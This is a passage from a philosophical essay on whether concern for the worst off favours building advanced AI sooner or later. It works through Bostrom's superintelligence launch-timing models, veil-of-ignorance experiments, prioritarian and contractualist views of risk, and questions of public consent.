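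The results of the students' rule depend heavily on where the minimum is set. With the invented economic systems above, a minimum of 20 would lead to light taxes, and a minimum of 25 would lead to widely shared ownership. Rawls's defenders expect endless disagreement about the right minimum. The rule also becomes ambiguous when lives are at risk. If the minimum must be guaranteed with certainty, the rule forbids any risk of catastrophe, as maximin does. If a high probability is enough, someone has to decide what that probability should be.

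*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies, with 2,508 participants in total, in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. The assistant could either help the players in the sparsest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players in the densest ones. Some participants chose between these principles before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

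Participants behind the veil were more likely to choose to have the assistant help the worst off. In the two largest studies, with about 890 participants each, the odds of this choice were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as among participants who knew their field. In a smaller study, the researchers showed people charts of the results and called the rules only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The difference in that study was not statistically significant, so the wording may explain part of the effect.

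The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Some would now lose the assistant's help if they kept the same principle. In one of the large studies, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%.

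Weidinger and colleagues concluded that fairness mattered more than caution. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice made on other grounds. The veil also had an effect when participants knew that the other players were programs, which is hard to attribute to fairness because it is unclear how anyone could treat a program unfairly.

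Putting the worst off first looks more popular in one experiment than in the other, partly because Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a guaranteed minimum. Neither experiment tested a choice about lethal risk. The students were dividing money, and the tree harvest was worth a bonus of at most £1.50. The AI assistant could only add to a player's harvest, so no choice could leave anyone worse off than she had started. Somebody always had the densest field, so the players could not all be unlucky together. A person who would share trees with the player in the sparsest field might still disagree with that player about whether to accept a 5% risk of extinction for a cure.

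## Does concern for the worst off favour building advanced AI sooner?

Some badly off people have good reason to want advanced AI sooner, because they may die before a safer version arrives. But hurrying helps them only if the benefits reach them in time and nothing safer could provide the same benefits. The case for hurrying is also weaker if a failure could leave people worse off than dead.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could help cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares a launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

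### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that, with a superintelligence's help, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

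(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. In the break-even formula, the gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 20/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. In later models, Bostrom lets people care less about later years, enjoy a better life after the launch, and value extra years less if they already have many. The first figure in the table is his, and the others follow from his formulas.

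| Assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same discount, and life is twice as good after the launch | 72% |
| The same again, and extra years are worth less to people who have many | 61% |

Bostrom put the 97% in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk", but he later told a commenter that calling it acceptable could be highly misleading. He warns in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. One reason is that a badly designed pause might move the work into secret military programmes or to countries that take less care.

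### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make a system safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, which does not discount the future, the best moment to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death today (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to the threshold in 8 months, and one that starts at 50% does so in 9.4 years.

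A higher death rate raises the threshold, because more people die during each year of waiting. Faster safety research lowers it, because each year of waiting removes more of the risk, but the risk also falls to the threshold sooner. If research removed half of the remaining risk each year, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would be only 3.9 years. If research achieved nothing, there would be no reason to wait.

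Researchers may learn most once they can study the finished system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause before release is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the scenarios where planners could also speed up development, doing so is best in his model whenever the starting risk is 50% or less.

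### People who cannot wait

The best time to launch differs from person to person. If success adds 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left breaks even at a risk of 20/30, or 67%, and someone with 60 years left at 20/80, or 25%. If success gives everyone 1,400 years, they break even at 99% and 96%, so they nearly agree about whether to launch at all but still disagree about when. The table applies the timing formula to each person, with safety research removing 10% of the remaining risk each year.

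| Years left without AI | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |

A poor quality of life has a similar effect. For example, two people might each have 40 years left, but one is so ill or poor that each year is worth a quarter as much to her. If success would give each of them 60 good years, the better-off person breaks even at a 33% risk of catastrophe and the worse-off person at 83%.

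Bostrom then argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off should make the best launch date earlier. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success, and people who are old or sick are less able to wait for better odds. He doesn't estimate how much earlier the date would be, since none of his models includes such a weighting.

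On average, poor people have worse lives and also less time left in which to wait for advanced AI, even though populations in poor countries are younger. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is smaller when he compares the years people have left, but it does not close.

Even someone with little time left to live can benefit from a short pause. In the scenario where safety research goes fastest at the start, a person with 10 years left has an 80% chance of surviving if developers launch advanced AI immediately. If they wait just under four months, her chance rises to about 84%, because the risk from the launch falls faster than her risk of dying beforehand grows. After 1.3 years, her chance is back to about 79%. Her interests are therefore a strong reason to avoid a ten-year delay, but not a reason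 to skip the first months of testing.

The people who decide when to launch advanced AI may have much longer to live than the worst off. Bostrom worries that if these decision-makers are never very old or very sick, they could keep seeing good reason to wait. When the planned launch date arrived, a new group of healthy decision-makers would have their own reasons to postpone it. However, the heads of AI companies stand to profit from an early launch, which gives them a reason not to delay.

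### Who is badly off in length of life?

A 75-year-old with five years left to live has less time left than almost anyone, but she has already lived longer than many people ever will. Whether she is badly off depends on the measure we use, and Bostrom considers four.

If we judge how well off people are by the years they have left, those close to death are the worst off. They also gain the most from an early launch of advanced AI, so giving them priority strengthens the case for building it sooner.

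If we measure how well off people are by the years they have already lived, the young count as worse off, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects this measure. In his example, two people aged 10 and 20 have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and the only dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just for having lived fewer years so far.

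If we compare total lifespans, the two have equal claims, since both would die at 30 without the therapy. In rich countries, Bostrom expects people now about 80 to have the shortest total lives. Younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress, and people who have reached 100 have already lived longer than most newborns will. Comparing total lifespans therefore gives young people in rich countries somewhat less weight, which favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, where more infants die, he leaves open whether it favours an earlier or a later launch.

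On Bostrom's fourth measure, a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years. Dying before then is bad, but living much longer adds little. This measure favours a considerably later launch, because most of the extra years are worth little and only people under about seventy have much to lose. Bostrom thinks the measure appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

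The full cup resembles the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that someone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has missed out on a fair share of life. As Bostrom explains, supporters of that view want healthcare to give priority to people who would otherwise fall short, but they need not think that later years are worth little. What they count as a fair share also depends on how long people normally live. If people normally lived to 500, someone who died at 75 shortly before a successful launch would seem to have been badly cheated.

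How we measure who is worst off can matter more than whether we give them priority at all. If a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old would both live to 80 without AI and to 100 if it succeeds, together they would gain 40 years from success and lose 70 in a catastrophe. Without priority, the break-even risk is therefore 40/110, or 36%. The table uses the slope of the square root curve to give extra weight to whoever is currently worse off on each measure.

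| Measure | Who gets more weight | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | Neither | 36% |
| Years left | The 70-year-old | 45% |
| Years already lived | The 20-year-old | 32% |
| Total years | Neither, since both would reach 80 | 36% |
| Full cup of seventy years | The 20-year-old | 0% |

The last figure is zero because neither of them would gain anything from living past 80, and the 20-year-old could lose 50 valuable years. The figure would be higher if success also made life better.

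Total years of life is the measure that best fits prioritarianism, since a person's well-being level covers their whole life. On that measure, the strongest claims belong to people who would otherwise die young, such as a 30-year-old with cancer or a child in a country with few doctors. Old people in rich countries are not especially badly off.

The weights in the table depend only on people's present positions, which is closest to how Bostrom describes priority. An ex post prioritarian, who looks at how lives turn out, also gives extra weight to the victims of a catastrophe. A 20-year-old who died in one would have had a far shorter life than either person could expect without AI. Applying the square root to total years in each outcome therefore lowers the break-even risk from 36% without priority to 29%, and applying it to years left lowers it to 24%. On this view the extra weight favours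 caution, so Bostrom's claim that priority favours an earlier launch is much more secure for someone who weights people by their prospects.

### Would the longer lives reach the worst off?

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch lengthens everybody's life at once. He notes that people in the leading country or company might gain more than others, but treats that question as beyond the scope of his paper.

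A delay between the launch of advanced AI and the arrival of its medical treatments would hurt the people whom an earlier launch is supposed to help. Suppose a treatment adds 20 years to people's lives but reaches them 20 years after the launch. Someone with a life expectancy of 10 more years and a constant yearly risk of death has only about a 14% chance of living that long. Her expected gain drops from 20 years to 2.7, and her break-even risk from 67% to 21%. For someone with a life expectancy of 60 more years, the break-even risk drops only from 25% to 19%. The two break-even risks are now nearly equal, so the special case for hurrying on behalf of the old and sick almost disappears. Bostrom himself expects new medicines from AI systems short of superintelligence to need long clinical trials and then more time to spread around the world. A superintelligence might shorten those steps, but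 it could not remove them without help from governments and health services.

Many people in poor countries die of diseases that doctors elsewhere already prevent or cure, so the obstacle is often access rather than discovery. Children still die for lack of malaria nets, for example. A superintelligence might make medicine so cheap that cost no longer mattered, but somebody would still have to decide to supply it to people who cannot pay. Today, far fewer people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America than in the leading countries. Access to chatbots is weak evidence about access to future medicine, but it gives no reason to expect the poorest people to get that medicine first.

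An average also does not show who gets the extra years. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined a case in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years, which would raise the world's average life expectancy by about four and a half hours. The table shows how the break-even risk changes with the share of people who benefit, assuming that everyone has 40 years left without AI and that we know in advance who will benefit.

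| Who gets 1,400 years | Utilitarian | Ex ante prioritarian | Ex post prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 97% | 97% | 83% |
| One person in ten | 77% | 55% | 33% |
| One person in a hundred | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| 3,000 people | 0.0013% | 0.0004% | 0.0002% |

If one person in ten benefits, a utilitarian would still accept a 77% risk of killing everyone, even though the other nine would face that risk without benefiting. Both kinds of prioritarian set a lower limit, because they give less weight to an extra century of life for someone who already has several. Their limits would be higher if the treatment went first to the people with the least time left.

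Many specialists expect the effects of AI to be badly distributed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts put the chance that inequality and unemployment would cause catastrophic harm within five years above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. They also put the chance above 10% for extreme concentration of power, environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous AI capabilities. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or severe damage to institutions, so some of these harms would be far smaller than the catastrophes that a limit on extinction risk is meant to prevent.

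Saeri and colleagues also asked who was most vulnerable. The experts named AI users and the general public, and held developers, governments and regulators most responsible for reducing the risks. The general public includes rich and poor people, so this answer doesn't show that the worst off are the most exposed. They seem likely to be the most exposed to an engineered pandemic, which would probably kill more people where there are fewer hospitals, and to job losses, which are harder on people without savings. But a cyberattack on banks and power grids might do more damage in rich countries.

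Unequal exposure to risk can reverse the argument for hurrying. In Bostrom's models, a launch either succeeds or kills everyone, so everyone faces the same risk. Suppose instead that a launch carries a 20% risk of extinction and a further 20% risk of a pandemic that kills only people in poor countries, and that success adds 20 years to everyone's life. A person in a rich country with 45 years left would break even at a 31% risk of death, so the launch is good for her because she faces only 20%. A person in a poor country with 35 years left would accept a higher risk, up to 36%, but the launch is bad for her because she faces 40%.

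### Medicine without the riskiest systems

A risk can be justified only by benefits that nothing safer could provide. Suppose a patient has 10 years left and would gain 20 more from a superintelligence. If ordinary research and less powerful AI could give her half of that gain, her choice is between 20 years without the launch and 30 with it. Her break-even risk is then 10/30, or 33%, instead of 67%.

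Better medicine also means people lose less by waiting. If it doubled average remaining life from 40 years to 80, the risk at which launching is best under the basic timing formula would fall from 19% to 10%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait would grow from 8 months to 6.6 years. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could delay the best launch date considerably, even before the breakthrough arrived, if people could see it coming. The effect is smaller in his more detailed models, partly because they discount the future and partly because most of the safety gains come soon after the system exists.

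A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper models the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Another saw a false choice between superintelligence and no progress, since AI tools could bring large benefits without being fully general or acting on their own. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He added that such progress has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as one more reason to hold any pause as late as possible, so that the most powerful tools are available during it.

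He also pointed out that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order could kill many people now alive before any superintelligence arrived. He thinks that if people could become safe from both disease and such disasters, even a view that counts only existing people would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

The case for building advanced AI sooner is strongest for people with diseases that neither existing treatments nor safer tools could cure in time. It is much weaker for the far larger number of people who are badly off because they lack money, clean water or medicines that already exist, since governments could help them now without advanced AI.

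### If failure is worse than death

Bostrom's calculations treat death as the worst possible outcome, which several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought was a mistake. One feared that AI would obey a few powerful people, who could then keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Another replied that there would be no economic reason to enslave anyone once machines did all work better than humans. The first answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, even when they don't need the labour.

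Such outcomes can matter a lot even if they are less likely than extinction. The medicine that would let people live for 1,400 years could also keep victims alive for that long. If every failure meant 1,400 years of life, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the simple model's break-even risk would fall from 97% to 1,360/2,800, or 49%. If each year were ten times as bad as that, it would fall to 9%.

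People who are badly off also lose much of their special reason to gamble if failure would be worse than death. Someone whose well-being is at 80 would lose 20 times as much by dying as someone at 4. But if failure would put both of them at −100, they would lose 180 and 104, so the better-off person would lose only 1.7 times as much. People who are poor and powerless today would probably also be the least able to escape this outcome. A prioritarian would give great weight to lives this bad, and under leximin, avoiding them would come before any benefit to people who are better off.

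One defender suggested that the paper deliberately excludes extreme suffering caused by AI, which might belong with the "arcane" considerations Bostrom sets aside, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. Another commenter replied that fates worse than death are not exotic, since some people suffer them every day. That reply seems right, because the possibility of torture or slavery doesn't depend on strange assumptions about the universe.

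Failure could also be milder than the models assume. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours would not necessarily kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of building one may be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction. But the possibility of survival raises the acceptable chance only if the survivors' lives are worth living. The case for an early launch depends heavily on how likely failure is to lead to quick death, a tolerable life or lasting misery, and nobody has good evidence about those probabilities.

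### Counting only the years of people alive now

Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. His first objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that the paper leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Responding to similar criticism, Bostrom said that he did not endorse the restriction to existing people as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

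A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tried to measure how much this restriction matters. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait for people who care only about themselves is 8 months. The commenter calculated that the wait would grow to 11 years if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

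But people would not share the sacrifice equally. Someone with 60 years left would lose about 3% of her life expectancy compared with her own best launch date, while someone with 10 years left would lose about 60%, because she would probably die before the launch. A prioritarian who counts people with little time left as badly off has reason to object to a delay that harms them so much more than others. Such a prioritarian might accept the delay if the young and healthy paid for better care and faster medical research in the meantime.

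Häggström's second objection is that the paper measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made the related point that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that many want to live in a world they understand.

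Bostrom thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Priority to the worse off would tip this balance slightly towards waiting, because giving extra weight to old people's interests also gives extra weight to their concern for the people they love, who are mostly younger. Bostrom agreed in the comments that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis, which he had put off. This is a large omission for a theory of what is good for existing people, because the survival of their children and communities may matter more to them than extra centuries of life.

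Häggström also fears that the paper invites people to use a bold conclusion and retreat to a modest one when challenged. A politician could cite it as a reason to speed up AI, and its author could then say he was only working out the consequences of an assumption. Kulveit raised the same worry, and Bostrom conceded that such use was plausible. This could happen with the comparison to surgery, which the paper presents as the right one without repeating that it considers only people alive today.

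The comparison also leaves out who makes the choice. A heart patient usually decides for herself whether to have an operation, and the operation endangers nobody else. A launch would put everyone at risk, including healthy people who would prefer to wait. Häggström points out that the paper does not mention consent.

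## Must those exposed to the risk agree to it or gain from it?

Several moral theories hold that a large benefit to other people is not enough to justify putting someone at risk. Under one, she must get a fair share of the advantages herself. Under another, her complaint about the risk must be weaker than the strongest complaint anyone else would have if the risk were not taken. Neither gives her a veto, because letting any one person block a risk would stop almost all technology.

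### Risks as part of a fair exchange

Hansson holds that people have a right not to have others put their health or property at risk. The right must have exceptions, since anyone who drives through a town endangers its residents. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, he looks for the rule that best describes these exceptions. Risk analysts usually ask only whether the total benefit exceeds the total risk. This test would let a Swedish factory endanger its neighbours' health as long as the rest of the country gained enough. But if every risk had to benefit the person who bore it, a resident of Stockholm could stop most of the city's traffic, because she gains nothing from strangers' journeys.

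Hansson tries to solve this problem by looking at exchanges of risk. Drivers endanger one another, and each gains from being allowed to drive. An exchange can also be indirect, as when someone breathes fumes from a nearby factory whose product she never uses, while people near a distant factory breathe fumes from making things she buys. But mutual gain is not enough. Hansson imagines a society whose upper class lives in safety while its lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everybody gains, but few would call the arrangement fair. His final proposal therefore permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

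A farmer in a region where few people use AI does nothing that endangers an AI company's shareholders, so she and they are not exchanging similar risks. The company might answer that she gains from modern technology as a whole, which has brought her vaccines and a mobile phone. Hansson calls his proposal preliminary and does not settle how much the system should include. If it includes all technology, almost any new risk would be acceptable, because she is probably better off than her great-grandparents were. If it includes only AI, the company has to show how AI will benefit her.

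The requirement that a person exposed to a risk gain from it is easy to meet when she is badly off. Suppose she is at level 4, a catastrophe would take her to 0, and the risk is 5%. Her expected level rises if success raises her by more than about 0.21, while someone at 80 would need a gain of about 4.2. Because people with little to lose need such small gains, most of their protection has to come from the requirement that the arrangement be "equitable". Hansson leaves open what a fair share is. Rawls's difference principle is one possible answer, and it would demand far more than 0.21.

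### Complaints instead of totals

According to contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon, who gave the view its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), illustrated it with a technician called Jones. During the World Cup final, Jones is trapped against live wires in a television station and is getting very painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author at Rethink Priorities explain that a contractualist would free him however many millions are watching, because each viewer can object only to what she herself would lose, and viewers cannot combine their objections into one that outweighs his.

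Contractualists disagree about how to weigh people's complaints when nobody knows who will be harmed. On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on how much the act lowers her expected well-being, so a small chance of death gives her only a weak complaint. On the ex post view, anyone who dies as a result has a full complaint for the loss of her life, however small the risk was.

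The philosopher Johann Frick defends ex ante contractualism with the example of mass vaccination. A vaccine may carry a very small risk of serious harm for each person and still be in everyone's interest. If millions of people take it, some will almost certainly suffer that harm. An ex ante contractualist can justify the programme to everyone beforehand, but an ex post contractualist would have to justify it to the people it harmed, whose losses are far greater than the protection any other individual received.

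The same reasoning threatens to rule out roads, air travel and building work. Scanlon, who originally took the ex post side, answered that people need only take reasonable precautions, because a principle that demanded more would be too confining to live under. His answer works for risky activity as a whole, since giving all of it up would ruin everyone's life, but it works less well for a single product that people could easily do without. Scanlon later moved towards the ex ante form.

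That form also has a problem. A government might hold a lottery to choose a few children for lethal experiments, to develop a vaccine that would save many more. Before the draw, the plan improves every child's chances of survival. Frick rules out the plan by dividing it into steps and asking whether each step can be justified to everyone when it is taken. By the time the experiments start, the victims are known, and nothing about their own prospects could justify the experiments to them.

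### One in a million for everyone

Suppose an AI system would give each of the world's 8 billion people a benefit worth one extra day of good life, at a one-in-a-million risk of death for each. Someone with 40 years left would lose about 21 minutes of expected life. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, whether the deaths are independent or everyone lives or dies together. If they are independent, close to 8,000 people will die, and there is practically no chance that fewer than 7,500 will. If everyone lives or dies together, almost certainly nobody will die, but there is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

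The ex ante contractualist compares 21 minutes with a day and goes ahead in both cases. In the first case, she knows that thousands will die so that the others each gain a day.

The ex post contractualist rejects the system in the first case, because each victim loses 40 years and nobody else would lose more than a day without it. Her answer in the second case depends on how she treats probabilities. If she weights each harm by the probability that anyone will suffer it, the scattered deaths keep their full weight, because some are certain, but extinction gets only a millionth of its full weight.

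| Form of contractualism | About 8,000 separate deaths | One-in-a-million chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ex post, discounting by the chance that anyone is harmed | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Ex post, no discounting | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The middle row strangely implies that a chance of human extinction is easier to justify than 8,000 deaths, though many people would say the opposite. The last row avoids this implication, but it would also forbid crossing a street, because doing so has a tiny chance of killing a bystander.

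Extinction could give each person a stronger complaint than her own death would, because her children would die too and nothing she cared about would continue. At a risk of one in a million, extinction would have to be about 68 times as bad for her as her own death to outweigh the extra day. At a risk of 1%, the chance of her own death alone shortens her expected life by 146 days, which a benefit of one day cannot justify even on the ex ante form.

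### The strongest complaint and the number of people

Contractualists usually let a complaint grow stronger the worse off the person is, so they agree with prioritarians that a loss at level 4 matters more than an equal loss at level 80. They disagree when many people are involved. Suppose both measure how much a gain or loss matters by the change in the square root of the person's level. A project would take 1 unit from one person at 4 and give 1 unit to each of several people at 80. The prioritarian approves once there are five people at 80, because their weighted gains then add up to more than the weighted loss. The contractualist compares the person at 4 with each of the others separately, and so rejects the project however many people would gain.

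But comparing people one by one can also protect the well off. Suppose a policy would take 40 units from one person who has 80 and give 1 unit to each of many people who have 4. Even with extra weight given to the worse off, her loss is about 11 times any one of their gains. A prioritarian would accept the policy if it helped at least 12 of the poorer people, while a strict contractualist would reject it however many it helped.

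AI risk produces a similar clash. The patient with 10 years left and the healthy person with 60 would each gain 20 years from a successful launch. At a 30% risk that everyone dies, a launch adds 11 years to the patient's life expectancy and subtracts 4 from the healthy person's. The patient's complaint against holding back would be stronger than the healthy person's complaint against launching, so a strict ex ante contractualist would launch even if nine people in ten were healthy.

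| Rule | Highest risk if 1 in 10 is a patient | Highest risk if 9 in 10 are patients |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's expected years | 27% | 57% |
| Strict ex ante contractualism | 36% | 36% |
| The same, with the patient's complaint counting double | 43% | 43% |
| Everyone exposed must gain | 25% | 25% |

Giving extra weight to the worse-off patient raises the contractualist limit here, as it often does for an ex ante prioritarian. The last row applies only the part of Hansson's criterion that requires an advantage for each person. The person who gains least determines that limit, so it is zero if even one person gains nothing.

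A limit that ignores the number of patients is hard to accept, and some contractualists let numbers count when the losses are similar in size. In an example from Rethink Priorities, you can either save Nora's life or save some number of other people from permanent paraplegia. Fischer and his co-author think that enough cases of paraplegia would outweigh her death, though no number of papercuts could. Losses of 4 years and 11 years are much closer in size than a papercut and a death, so these contractualists would probably side with the nine healthy people.

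### Today's poor and the risk of extinction

Fischer and his co-author used the ex ante form to argue that donors should usually help poor people alive today before trying to prevent extinction. In one of their cases, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average and helping Amy half a life, but they think you should probably help Amy, because her claim is much stronger than any one of theirs. Hansson has a similar case, in which a factory must either send in a repairman who would face a 90% risk of death or expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a risk of 0.1%. He thinks it can be rational to spare the repairman, although that raises the expected number of deaths from 0.9 to 10.

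A malaria net reduces a particular child's risk of death much more than a donation to prevent an asteroid strike does, so on this view the child's claim comes first, even though the asteroid threatens everyone. Counting possible future people makes little difference, because any one of them is extremely unlikely to exist.

Following this conclusion can mean saving far fewer lives. Suppose a sum spent on nets would lower the risk of death by one in 1,000 for each of 1,000 children, and the same sum spent on AI safety would lower it by one in 100,000 for everyone alive. On average, the nets would save one life and the safety work would save 80,000. If a reduction of one in 100,000 is trivial compared with a reduction of one in 1,000, the contractualist has to choose the nets.

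Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, considers a choice between saving one patient who is dying of a disease and vaccinating the whole population against it. A view that always puts a certain benefit for one person before a tiny chance of an equal benefit for each of many others would save the patient even if the vaccine would save millions, and he thinks nobody should take such a view seriously. The objection is a particular problem for ex ante contractualism, because the best argument for it was that it allowed mass vaccination. Contractualists can avoid the objection by adding up many small reductions in the risk of death, but their view is then close to comparing expected deaths.

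Fischer and his co-author concede that preventing an AI catastrophe would take priority if the risk to people now alive were high enough and donors could reduce it enough. They doubt that most people should believe this, because estimates differ so much and a donation is likely to change so little. Their doubt is much less persuasive when a government or company is deciding whether to launch. If holding back would remove a 5% risk of death for everyone, it would do 50 times as much for each person as the nets in the example do for each child, and the world's poorest people would be among those protected.

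A risk of torture or permanent servitude could also reverse the priority. Fischer and his co-author think that lowering one person's risk of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% may matter more than lowering another's risk of death from 20% to 10%. They add that contractualists might still ignore very remote risks of this kind, because it would be hard to explain to a child with malaria why such a risk took priority over hers.

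People in the distant future have weaker grounds for complaint than one might expect. In Mogensen's example, Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, and if she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Waiting would be better, but the blind child could not complain, since she would otherwise never have existed. Mogensen argues that Hiroko therefore plausibly has no obligation to wait. Decisions about AI will also affect who is born. If people in a bleak future had lives worth living, few of them could say that an earlier generation's choice had left them worse off. Prioritarians can still count such a future as worse than one with better lives, because they rank outcomes whether or not anyone has a complaint.

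### Consent without a veto

Theories about complaints and fair shares let a philosopher or an official decide on other people's behalf, but Häggström wants the people at risk to have a say. He imagines a taxi driver who sees a bridge start to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that, unlike the driver, the head of an AI company who releases a potentially dangerous system has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives may depend on it.

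A patient can refuse a medical treatment after hearing about its risks. If everyone had the same right over a technology that affects the whole world, a single refusal could stop it. In Hansson's example, you could forbid me to drive in your town, I could forbid you to heat your house with a coal fire, and we would end in a society of stalemates. Asking what people would agree to under ideal conditions doesn't help much either, because they may follow different rules for choosing under uncertainty, as the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi showed.

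Häggström accepts that individual consent cannot work on this scale, but he thinks companies still need democratic consent from the population as a whole. Even if nothing went badly wrong, advanced AI would probably disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it would be unjust to do this without asking people. Proper consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

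A public statement signed by figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon similarly calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Companies have been slow to consult the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of their safety policies, gave one developer a zero for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions panels of different affected groups among proposals for setting limits.

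Voting settles who should decide, but a majority can still treat the worst off badly. In the example with patients and healthy people, suppose everyone votes in her own interest. If one person in ten is a patient, the majority sets the limit at 25%. If nine in ten are patients, the majority sets it at 67%. The minority loses either way. National elections also leave out most of the people exposed. If Americans voted to accept a 5% risk of extinction, they would be consenting on behalf of the farmer, who had no vote and may have no share in the benefits.

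### What people say they would accept

Few surveys ask people whether they would accept a stated risk of catastrophe in return for a stated benefit. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports one such survey of 933 Australians. About half would refuse even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If expected years of life were all that mattered, someone with 40 years left would accept a risk of up to 33% for the extra 20 years alone. The respondents may have been thinking of their children, or doubted that the benefits would arrive. Only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

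Noetel also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support waiting 50 years. But someone who expects to live only ten more years would probably die before even the shorter delay ended, and a large majority in favour of waiting can easily include very few such people.

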